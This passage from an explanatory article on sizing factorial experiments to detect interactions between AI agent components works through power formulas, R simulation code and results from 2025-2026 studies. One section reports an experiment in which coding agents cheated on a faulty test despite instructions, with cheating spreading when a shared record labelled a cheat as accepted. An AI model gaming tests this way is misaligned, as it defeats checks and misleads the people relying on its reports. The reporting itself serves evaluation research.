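But mixing up the definitions can ruin a sample-size calculation. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) provides methods for factorial experiments with yes-or-no outcomes and uses Yates's halved interaction. In a two-by-two experiment, an interaction of 0.1 under this definition is a 20-point difference of differences. An evaluator who wants to detect a 20-point difference but enters 0.2 would plan for 40 points and use only a quarter of the runs they need.

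Pashley and colleagues use data from Libgober, who emailed 96 lawyers in California under names that signalled the sender's race and also varied the sender's gender and income. Lawyers answered 18 of the 48 emails with white-sounding names and 9 of the 48 with Black-sounding names, a difference of 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. The difference was 25 points for low-income senders and 12.5 for high-income senders, so the interaction is −12.5 points, or about −6 as Pashley and colleagues define it. By the formula above, the standard error of the −12.5-point estimate is about 18, twice that of the overall difference, so the emails provide almost no evidence on whether income changes the effect of race.

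### When the comparison is with an earlier study

Researchers often find an effect in an experiment with two cells and then run a second experiment to see whether another condition removes it. According to Uri Simonsohn on his blog Data Colada, if the condition removes the effect completely, the second experiment needs twice as many participants per cell to match the power of the first. It also has four cells instead of two, so if the first experiment had 100 participants, the second needs 400.

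The rule follows from the same variances. The first experiment estimates a difference between two cells, with variance 2*s*²/*n*. The second estimates an interaction of the same size from four cells, with variance 4*s*²/*n*, so *n* has to double to maintain power. Keeping the old *n* lowers power from 80% to 51%. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, the interaction is 0.7 times as large and the second experiment needs about four times as many participants per cell, or 800 in total. Simonsohn estimates that crossovers need only 30% to 50% more per cell.

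Gelman's multiple is 1 when an effect exists in only one group. Simonsohn's is different because he uses a different baseline. Gelman's main effect is an average over both groups, so an effect of 40 in one group and 0 in the other counts as 20. Simonsohn starts from the full 40, measured only in the group where it occurs. Both are right, but Simonsohn's rule is the better guide for an evaluator who has already tested a tool in the configuration where it works.

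For the strong version of the agent, a two-cell test of the tool with memory switched on needs about 46 runs per cell, or 92 in total, to detect a rise from 15% to 40%. Showing that this gain depends on memory takes 460 runs, five times as many.

Simonsohn's example is a psychology paper from 1988, in which people rated cartoons as funnier while holding a pen between their teeth than between their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second tested whether the effect weakened when people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. This test needed at least 62 people per cell, but the researchers used 21. They took the lack of a significant result as support for their theory.

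Simonsohn also suggests why so many underpowered studies report an interaction. Researchers test the effect separately in each condition, find that it is significant in only one, and conclude that the conditions differ. Suppose that a tool helps equally with and without memory, and that each separate test has 50% power. In half of all experiments, exactly one test will be significant, and researchers using this method would conclude that there is an interaction when there is none. Detecting an interaction requires testing the difference between the two effects directly.

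*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) extends this approach to 12 types of interaction, classified by shape and by the size of the separate effects. The shape matters most. A second factor can reverse the first factor's effect, remove it or merely reduce it. For typical effects in psychology, with 80% power and different people in every cell, *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) gives sample sizes of 256 participants for a reversal, 1,024 for a complete removal and 5,575 for a partial reduction. The last is about 22 times the first, an even larger multiple than Gelman's 16. The 5,575 figure depends on the assumption that a partial reduction is typically between a fourth and a fifth as large as a median main effect, which may be too small. Schweizer and Köppel also consider Gelman's account too pessimistic because it leaves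 out reversals.

Sommet and colleagues then checked 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals. The median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 0.18. They also simulated about 900 million datasets to test three ways to gain power without adding participants:

- **One-sided tests** raised power by 21%. A researcher who commits in advance to looking for an interaction in one direction can use a threshold of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the strong version of the agent, this raises power with 50 runs per cell from 46% to 58%. It suits an evaluator who only wants to know whether two components are more dangerous together, but it gives up on detecting interference.
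- **Mixed designs**, in which each person experiences both levels of one factor, raised power by 75%. The equivalent for a language model is to run the same items in several cells.
- **Planned contrasts** raised power by 62% when the second factor removed the effect completely. In that pattern three cells are equal and one stands out, so the researcher compares that one with the average of the others.

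The third method, which compares the agent that has both components with the average of the other three cells, is a good test for an interaction only if each component does nothing alone. In the strong version, it would take only about 31 runs per cell. But if the gains added up, with rates of 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, the last cell would still be 6.7 points above the average of the others. With enough runs, that difference would be significant even though there is no interaction.

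### Checking the calculation by simulation

A simulation replaces the algebra with a large number of imaginary experiments. The evaluator writes down the four success rates they want to be able to detect, generates random results for each cell, runs the planned analysis and records whether the interaction is significant. After thousands of repetitions, the share of significant results is the power. This takes a few lines in the statistics language R:

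```r
p <- c(0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40)  # neither, memory, tool, both
n <- 50                         # runs per cell
significant <- replicate(10000, {
  rate <- rbinom(4, n, p) / n
  interaction <- rate[4] - rate[3] - rate[2] + rate[1]
  se <- sqrt(sum(rate * (1 - rate)) / n)
  abs(interaction / se) > 1.96
})
mean(significant)
```

The simulated power should be within a point or two of the formula's 46%. With 10,000 repetitions, the simulation's standard error is about half a point, and the formula is an approximation that is slightly off for small cells. Changing 0.40 to 0.25 should give roughly 8%, and restoring 0.40 with *n* = 115 should give roughly 80%. Setting the last rate to 0.20 removes the interaction, so the share of significant results should then be close to 5%. If it is much higher, the planned test produces too many false positives.

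For a two-by-two experiment with independent runs, the simulation only confirms the formula. It is more useful when the analysis is more complicated, for example when cells have different numbers of runs, the same items appear in every cell, or the evaluator plans to use logistic regression. Changing the lines that generate and analyse the data is usually easier than deriving a new formula. The evaluator must also state all four success rates, which makes it hard to assume a "medium" interaction without noticing what it implies. Jones provides similar code for continuous outcomes, and *The ‘No-Way’ Interactions* has code for checking Simonsohn's rule.

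### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With 50 runs per cell in the strong version of the example, the interaction estimate has a standard error of 10.8 points, so it must exceed about 21 points to be significant. The true interaction is 20 points, so the significant estimates are all too high, averaging about 29 points.

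In Gelman's case, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors and the significant estimates average 2.4, more than three times too large. The exaggeration is greater for the mild version of the agent. The true interaction is 5 points, but an estimate must reach about 20 points to be significant, and the significant positive estimates average about 25 points, five times the true value. About one in eleven significant results would have the wrong sign, which would falsely imply that memory and the code tool interfere with each other.

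A significant result is also more likely to be a false positive when the study has low power. Schweizer and Köppel recommend calculating the probability that a significant finding is real, which depends on power and on how plausible the effect was beforehand. Suppose one in five pairs of components that an evaluator tests really interact. With 80% power, 16% of tests are true detections and 4% are false positives, so a significant result is real 80% of the time. With 8% power, true detections fall to 1.6% of tests while false positives stay at 4%, so a significant result is real less than 30% of the time.

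Replication results from psychology and economics fit this account. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of 131 attempts to replicate published findings, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is probably not the only reason interactions replicated less often. Researchers who find no main effect can search subgroups until an interaction turns up, and errors in measuring either factor weaken an interaction further.

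The exaggeration carries over to the next experiment if someone uses the published estimate to plan it. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical pilot study of 200 patients, in which 94% of treated patients survive, compared with 90% of the rest. The estimated effect is 4 points, with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is 1 point, a trial planned around the pilot's estimate needs 16 times as many patients as planned. Detecting an interaction half as large as the true effect multiplies the sample by 16 again, to roughly 250 times the planned size.

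The same thing can happen to an evaluator who tries a few combinations of components, picks the most striking one and plans a larger experiment around it. In the mild version, an evaluator whose pilot with 50 runs per cell happened to find a significant 25-point interaction would estimate that about 70 runs per cell were enough to confirm it. About 1,670 are actually needed, so the larger experiment would probably find nothing, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the combination was safe.

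## How large interactions between agent components turn out to be

An evaluator must assume an interaction size before calculating a sample size, and a small pilot is a poor guide to how large the interaction is. Gelman's working assumption, that an interaction is half as large as the main effect, comes from psychology and medicine. In 2026 several researchers published more direct evidence from factorial experiments on AI agents. Most of these researchers were studying other questions, so they measured main effects well but interactions much less precisely.

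### Five components in every combination

*More Is Not Always Better* describes the most complete of these experiments, which tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. In the main setting, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered the same 100 questions with each combination. Each question requires several steps of reasoning over retrieved facts, and each answer scores from 0 to 1 depending on how closely its words match the correct answer.

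A model with only main effects, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 average scores. Adding an interaction for each of the ten pairs of components raises this to 93.7%, but the larger model is less accurate at predicting scores left out of the fit. *More Is Not Always Better* concludes that the effects are mainly additive, so engineers can assess each component independently.

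That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them averaged 0.043, and this gap accounts for about 86% of the variation. Part of the gap arose because the instructions for the tools also told the agent how to submit an answer. With one effect this large, a model without interactions would fit well even if the other four components interacted a good deal with each other.

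Chance error is also large. For one interaction, which combines eight cells, the paper gives a standard deviation across questions of 0.89, so each cell contributes a variance of about 0.1 per question (0.89² ÷ 8). This implies a standard error of about 0.022 for an interaction between two components, averaged over the levels of the other three, and a minimum detectable interaction of about 0.06.

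All ten interactions are smaller than that. Calculated from the 32 scores, they range from −0.019 to +0.031, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.013. If no components interacted, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.018. The data are therefore consistent with perfect additivity, but also with real interactions of about 0.03 between several pairs, as large as the main effect of planning. They make it unlikely that any pair has an average interaction half as large as the 0.16 main effect of tools.

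Averaging over the other components can hide an interaction that appears only in some settings. For an agent with tools, adding structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212, and adding both lowered it only to 0.271. The interaction between reasoning and reflection was therefore +0.126 for agents with tools, but −0.048 for those without. The difference of about 0.175 is a three-way interaction, the amount by which the interaction between two factors changes when a third is added.

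The 95% interval for this three-way interaction runs from 0.004 to 0.352. *More Is Not Always Better* rightly calls the estimate exploratory. It is the largest interaction in the data, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. An experiment of this size could reliably detect a three-way interaction only if it were about 0.25 or larger, which is nearly the best agent's entire score.

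Repeating some of the cells with ten random seeds reduced the estimated interaction between reasoning and reflection, for agents with tools, from 0.126 to 0.045. A follow-up experiment sized to detect the first estimate would have needed about eight times as many runs to detect the second. In a single run with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the same interaction was −0.02. The three-way interaction was also close to zero when the small model solved mathematics problems instead.

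The components were also only paragraphs in a prompt. The memory component was an instruction of about 300 characters to keep track of facts, with no separate place to store them. When the experimenter reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the correlations between the old and new rankings of the agents were only 0.14 to 0.49. Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components. The results are weak evidence for or against large interactions in a current agent with real memory.

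### Tools that do the same job

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* reports a clearer interaction in its eight-cell experiment on translating mathematics into computer-checkable language. The three tools were feedback from the compiler (the program that checks the code), a search tool for definitions, and a smaller model trained specifically for translation. The agent attempted the same 400 theorems in every cell. An attempt succeeded if the code compiled and two AI judges agreed that it expressed the original theorem.

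Search raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points for agents without compiler feedback, but by only 1.2 points for agents with it. The interaction of −11.1 points is about a third the size of the main effect of feedback (32.3 points) but larger than the main effect of search (6.8 points). The published intervals for the main effects imply a standard error of about 3.3 points for each interaction, so this one is unlikely to be due to chance.

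The tools probably interact because they overlap. Both draw on the same installed software, and an agent that can read the compiler's error messages already learns much of what it would otherwise look up. The translation model shows a similar pattern. It adds 3.9 points without feedback but subtracts 2.0 with it. This interaction of −5.9 points is less certain because it is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero.

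The agent with no tools made a single attempt instead of working in a loop, so its cell is not quite comparable with the others. In the four cells with the translation model, which avoid this problem, the interaction between search and feedback is still −9.8 points, although the standard error rises to 4.7.

Changing the outcome measure makes a bigger difference. If any translation that compiles counts as a success, even an unfaithful one, the interaction between search and feedback in the same runs becomes −23.6 points. Feedback alone brings the compilation rate above 90%, which leaves search little room to improve it. The effect of feedback also varied with the type of theorem. It raised the success rate by 53 points in complex analysis but by only about 20 in algebra and topology. A typical interaction size from one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to another, even with the same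 agent.

### The same scaffold on different models

Scaffolds also interact with the models inside them. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and the "multi-agent" scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. "Map-reduce" splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored answers.

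The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Still, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions. A drop of that size in one of four configurations accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation because yes-or-no outcomes vary so much between answers.

The same is true of interactions. In the strong version of the earlier agent example, the 20-point interaction between memory and the code tool accounts for 1.6% of the variation. A small share of the variation is therefore poor evidence that an interaction is too small to matter.

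In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) also rely on shares of variance. They tested three models with two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, in more than 25,000 runs. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, and they conclude that the scaffold contributes little. That may well be right on average for these two scaffolds, but a figure averaged over models and domains can't show whether a scaffold makes a large difference to one model in one domain.

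Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues suggests that how much help benefits an agent can depend heavily on the task. They gave agents some of the steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on a machine-learning task, where the procedure is well defined, but agents identifying molecules from spectra improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

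In the experiment by Gringras, the average effects of scaffolds conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Effect of ReAct | Effect of multi-agent | Effect of map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
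| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The figures are changes in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with answering directly. The effect of map-reduce differs between two models by a median of about 8 points, slightly more than its average effect. The other two scaffolds had average effects of less than 1 point, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for counting a scaffold as equivalent to none. But the effect of the multi-agent scaffold differs by almost 8 points between Llama 4 and GPT-5.2.

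The contrast is greatest on the sycophancy questions. Map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an interaction of 35.6 points. Gringras chose this pair as the clearest example, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. But with about 500 questions per cell, the interaction's standard error is at most 4.5 points, and choosing an extreme pair can't explain a difference about eight times that size.

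Some of the interaction between models and map-reduce comes from the way the test works. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. On a sample of questions about bias and truthfulness, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The missing options probably don't explain Opus's result on sycophancy, because in a separate experiment Opus resisted the user's opinion more often without options (75% of answers) than with them (42%).

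Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a similar spread on tests of capability. Five models attempted 139 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web or reading files, up to three times with each of three scaffolds. On the 86 harder tasks, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat ReAct by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 19 for Haiku 4.5, but by only 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5. The average gain is 15 points, and the median difference in gain between two models is also 15 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but Opus gained the most on these tasks.

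The exact sizes are uncertain because they exclude attempts interrupted by an error in Anthropic's software. Counting those attempts as failures halves Opus's gain to 14 points and reduces its lead over GPT-5.5 from 26 points to 12. ReAct also came with different tools, including a full web browser, so the comparison mixes the effects of the scaffold and the tools.

Starace also predicted that making a plan first would help most on tasks that involve reading documents. Of ten comparisons, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. Two of the models had already solved every harder document task with ReAct, so planning could not have improved their results on those tasks. The experiment had almost 6,000 runs, but only 16 of its 139 tasks involved reading documents, so it was unlikely to show whether the prediction was right.

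### A warning that stops working

Some of the largest interactions appear when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the 17 experiments had 84 agents per condition.

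One experiment varied two factors: whether an honest teammate warned the agent about a faulty test, and whether the team's shared record labelled another agent's cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% cheated if it labelled the cheat as accepted.

At most 100% of agents can cheat, so the warning can have lowered cheating by at most 18 points when the record showed that the cheat had succeeded. In another of Vaid's experiments, with no labels in the record, a warning lowered cheating by 43 points, from 64% to 21%. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests an interaction of at least 25 points. An evaluator who tested the warning only in teams with unlabelled records would have judged it a fairly good safeguard.

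With 84 agents per cell and cheating rates like these, the minimum detectable interaction is about 23 points. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect the interaction Vaid found, but it would have missed a 10-point interaction most of the time. Vaid chose sample sizes by simulation, using rates from earlier experiments in the series. This is normally risky, but it worked here because the effects were so large that the experiment would have had enough power even if Vaid had considerably overestimated them.

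The effect an evaluator finds also depends heavily on the model tested, and here it ranged from zero to 77 percentage points. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 Opus agents that could see an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

Having many agents doesn't guarantee power either. In one experiment with 9,167 agents, cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Vaid acknowledges that the experiment had little power to detect this difference. Agents in the same network influence one another, and there were only 12 networks.

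### Are interactions half as large as main effects?

The table compares interactions with main effects in the experiments that allow it. Figures are in percentage points, except in the first row, where they are in hundredths of a point on a 0-to-1 scale. The standard errors are rough calculations from published figures. For interactions with the model, the table gives the median absolute difference between two models, because the largest difference would exaggerate the size of the interaction.

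| Source | Factors | Main effect of the first factor | Interaction | Standard error of the interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *More Is Not Always Better* | Reflection and structured reasoning | +0.6 | +3.1 | 2.2 |
| *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* | Search and compiler feedback | +6.8 | −11.1 | 3.3 |
| *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* | Translation model and compiler feedback | +0.9 | −5.9 | 3.3 |
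| Gringras | Map-reduce and model | −7.3 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Starace | Planning, acting and reviewing roles, and model | +15 | 15 | 6 |

In every row, the interaction is at least as large as the main effect of the first factor, but it can be much smaller than the main effect of the second. The interaction between search and compiler feedback is 1.6 times the main effect of search, so detecting it takes about 1.5 times as much data as detecting that main effect. The same interaction is only a third of the main effect of feedback, so detecting it takes 34 times as much data as detecting the main effect of feedback. Gelman's factor of 16 falls between these two ratios.

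An evaluator who plans around "half the main effect" should therefore say which main effect they mean. Given these experiments, half the weaker component's effect looks fairly cautious, but half the stronger one's could be far too optimistic.

Engineers who plan factorial experiments usually expect two-factor interactions to be smaller than main effects, and three-factor interactions to be smaller still. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure such regularities.

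This expectation makes sense when the factors are settings such as temperature and pressure and the engineer changes each one only moderately. Many curved relationships are almost straight over a short range, and the effects are then nearly additive. An agent component, however, is either present or absent, and it may do another component's job or make that job possible. Even in engineering there are exceptions, such as a ball bearing whose life increased fivefold when two changes were made together.

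A factor with almost no main effect can still have large interactions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had an average effect of 0.4 points, but that average includes changes of 17 and 19 points in opposite directions. Engineers often drop such factors early to save money, assuming they are unlikely to interact with anything, and here they would have missed a large interaction.

Typical interactions are probably smaller than the table suggests, because researchers are more likely to write about large ones and chance error makes small ones look bigger than they are. The interaction in the first row, for example, has the largest estimate of the ten pairs in its experiment, but it is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

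None of these experiments firmly establishes the interaction that worries safety evaluators most, in which two components together make an agent far more capable than their separate gains would suggest. The well-supported interactions are between overlapping tools, between scaffolds and models, and between a safeguard and the condition that defeats it. The estimates of components reinforcing each other are either too noisy, like the three-way interaction of 0.175, or too close to zero, like the 5.3 points in the earlier experiment on fact return and skill return. There is not yet enough evidence to say how large a dangerous interaction usually is, so evaluators need another basis for choosing a sample size.

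### Starting from the smallest interaction that matters

A better starting point is the smallest interaction that would change a decision. This depends on what people will do with the result, so an evaluator can work it out before running any evaluations.

For the earlier agent with memory and a code tool, the developer promised extra safeguards above a 30% success rate. If the separate gains simply add, the agent will succeed 20% of the time with both components. An interaction of 10 points would raise that to the threshold, so 10 points is the smallest interaction that matters for this decision.

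| Interaction | Success rate with both components | Runs per cell for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 25% | 1,670 |
| 10 points | 30% | 435 |
| 15 points | 35% | 200 |
| 20 points | 40% | 115 |

The evaluator needs about 435 runs per cell, or 1,740 in all. If there is no interaction, an experiment of that size also has about an 80% chance of ruling out one as large as 10 points. Detecting the 5-point interaction in the mild version of the example would take almost four times as many runs, but an agent that succeeds 25% of the time doesn't trigger the safeguards anyway. If the developer cares only about this one combination, the single-cell test against the threshold is simpler.

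Where there is no formal threshold, the evaluator can base one on harm. Over 10,000 attempts, each percentage point of interaction means 100 more successes. Someone responsible for the decision then has to say how many more would justify a different safeguard. If the answer is 500, the smallest interaction that matters is 5 points, and the evaluator should plan for 1,670 runs per cell. This judgement is uncomfortable, but an evaluator who plans around a pilot estimate still makes it implicitly.

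Gringras followed part of this approach by choosing the 2-point margin before collecting data. That margin applied to each scaffold's average effect and would be much harder to use for interactions. With safety scores around 75% and independent answers, detecting a 2-point difference in how a scaffold affects two models would take about 14,700 answers per cell, while Gringras had about 2,500 for most models. Evaluators should therefore set separate margins for main effects and interactions.

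A pilot is still useful for estimating the success rates, which determine how much results vary, and for finding items that are too easy or too hard. Errors in those rates change the calculated sample size much less than errors in the estimated size of the interaction. Mistaking a 15% success rate for 20% in one cell would raise the sample size by about 6%, while mistaking a 10-point interaction for a 20-point one would cut it by almost three-quarters.

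Adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score by 0.07 with the small Llama model and raised it by 0.07 with the large one. The experiment should therefore use the model that customers will get, because an effect measured on a cheaper model may have the wrong sign.

Sometimes the budget is too small for the smallest interaction that matters. With 200 runs per cell, the evaluator in the example could reliably detect only interactions of at least 15 points and would have about a 48% chance of detecting one of 10 points. A 10-point interaction would still matter, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would need safeguards whatever the budget. The evaluator should report both the smallest interaction that matters, 10 points, and the smallest that the experiment could reliably detect, 15 points.

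## Getting more precision from the same test items

An evaluator who can't do enough runs may be able to get more information from each one. In evaluations of language models, unlike most experiments on people, every cell can use the same items, and a model can attempt an item many times without remembering its earlier attempts. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again. The sample sizes calculated so far don't take advantage of shared items or repeated attempts.

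### Variation between items and between runs

Miller splits the variance of a score into item variance, which arises because some items are harder than others, and run variance, which arises because a model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Running each item *K* times divides the run variance by *K* but leaves the item variance unchanged. In Miller's example, success rates on individual items are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which gives an item variance of 1/12 and a run variance of 1/6. Running each item twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

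Sharing items between cells (a paired design) reduces the variance that comes from sampling items. If the sample happens to contain many hard items, scores fall in both cells, and most of that drop cancels in the difference between them. In another of Miller's examples, two models' success rates on individual items correlate at 0.5. By Miller's formula, pairing then halves the item variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. (The paper gives 1/9 by mistake.) With 198 shared items, increasing the runs per item from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

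### The sample size for four cells

The same reasoning applies to an interaction. Suppose that, over many runs of one item, the agent succeeds 10% of the time with neither component, 20% with memory alone, 30% with the code tool alone and 70% with both. The interaction on that item is 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30 percentage points. The interaction for the whole evaluation is the average of these item-level interactions.

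Let *v* be the variance of the item-level interaction across items, *r* the sum of the four cells' run variances, and *K* the number of runs per item in each cell. Extending Miller's formula from two cells to four gives, for 80% power,

items needed = 7.84 × (*v* + *r*/*K*) ÷ (target interaction)².

The 7.84 is 2.8², as before. Differences in difficulty between items matter only if they make the interaction vary from item to item. An item that the agent always solves or always fails has an interaction of zero.

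Suppose *v* is 0.02, the run variance is 0.12 in each cell (so *r* is 0.48), and the target is 10 points.

| Runs per item in each cell | Items needed to detect 10 points | Total runs | Minimum detectable interaction with 40 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 392 | 1,568 | 31 points |
| 2 | 204 | 1,632 | 23 points |
| 4 | 110 | 1,760 | 17 points |
| 8 | 63 | 2,016 | 13 points |
| 32 | 28 | 3,584 | 8 points |
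| Unlimited | 16 | – | 6 points |

With 40 items, no number of runs brings the minimum detectable interaction below about 6 points. Only more items can do that.

Running each item several times reduces the number of items needed but increases the total number of runs. The design with 63 items takes about 450 more runs than the one with 392. If good items are plentiful, it is better to run each one once. If they are expensive, repetition is worthwhile. With these variances, eight runs per item is about the cheapest choice when writing a new item costs as much as ten runs.

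*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes stopping early on items where the model behaves consistently and using the saved runs on uncertain ones. The risk is stopping early on an item the model solves only rarely, because an agent that solves an item 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row.

The 6-point floor applies to conclusions about items beyond the 40 tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the evaluator cares only about the 40 items, perhaps because they are a complete list of prohibited tasks, *v* drops out of the formula and enough runs can detect an interaction of any size. More often, the items are examples of a broader danger, so an interval based only on reruns is too narrow.

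### Which kind of variation is larger

Wang measured both kinds of variation for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run variance was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run per item. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4, because each method removes a different source of noise.

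Wang also found, as a rule of thumb, that pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference between two models with similar success rates *p*, from 2*p*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *p*). The theory predicts a run variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/2 for each model, or 0.12 when *p* is 40%, as in the example above. At that success rate, an unpaired experiment would need about 750 different items in each cell to detect 10 points, while a paired one would need 392 shared items.

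These figures may not carry over to agents. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran language models ten times per task on GAIA, the general-assistant tasks that Starace used. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. In that case, run variance is small, but the item-level interaction can still vary a great deal.

For example, suppose an agent's results never change between runs. On 15% of tasks it needs both memory and the tool, so the interaction on those tasks is 100 points. On another 5% either one is enough, so the interaction is −100 points. On the rest, the interaction is zero. The average is again 10 points, but *v* is now 0.19 and *r* is zero. The evaluator needs 149 tasks however often they run each one. With 40 tasks, they could detect only interactions of about 19 points or more.

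A pilot with several runs per item can show which situation the evaluator is in, but the item-level interactions it measures contain leftover run noise, which inflates their variance. With five runs per item, the first example would give an apparent *v* of 0.02 + 0.48/5 = 0.116, almost six times the true value, so the evaluator would underestimate the benefit of more runs. Subtracting the estimated run noise fixes this. Without such a correction, Wang's estimates of the item variance on a mathematics test were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

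Analysing the finished experiment is simpler. The evaluator averages each item's runs in each cell, calculates the interaction for each item, and divides the standard deviation of these interactions by the square root of the number of items. The result is a standard error that includes both kinds of noise.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, can reduce run variance, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and may turn run variance into item variance. It can also create an interaction. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 30% of the time with neither component, 45% with either one alone and 60% with both, so there is no interaction. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so its success rates become 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, an interaction of 100 percentage points.

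For questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends recording the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the run variance without changing the model, but it doesn't work for an agent that acts in many steps.

Averaging over repeated attempts measures how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker who can check the results may keep trying. If every item had the success rates in the strong version of the earlier example (10%, 15%, 15% and 40%), the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65%, 80%, 80% and 99%. The interaction would shrink from 20 points to 4, although the agent would be more dangerous in every cell. Evaluators who repeat items can report both the single-attempt success rate and the chance of at least one success.

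### Related items counted as independent

The formula assumes that items are independent, but many test sets contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The adjusted standard error was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test with 250 problems, each translated into several languages, but on another reading test the adjustment changed it by only 10%.

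Pairing removes the difficulty that related items share, but not an interaction that they share. For example, if ten hacking tasks use the same large codebase, all ten may need memory and the code tool together. The evaluator can average the item-level interactions within each codebase and treat each codebase as one item. This works well if the groups are similar in size. If they aren't, the evaluator can resample whole groups with software like that described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026).

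Repeated runs of the same item are also correlated. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 40 tasks 50 times in every cell and treats each cell's 2,000 results as independent. With success rates around 40%, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of about 2.2 points for the interaction. The correct figure is 6.9 points for the agent whose results never change between runs.

A subtler version of this mistake can occur in statistical models. Starace used a logistic regression to test whether scaffold effects differed between models. The regression gave each task its own difficulty, but it assumed that a scaffold helps a given model equally, in log-odds, on every task. If this assumption is wrong, the standard errors are too small. Starace's result would hold even if the standard errors should have been twice as large, because the test statistic was 83 and the threshold for significance was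 15.5.

### Judges, prompts and scaffolds

Some sources of error don't shrink as the number of items grows. Many evaluations use a second language model, called a judge, to score answers. If the judge is too lenient, the average score will be too high no matter how many items are added.

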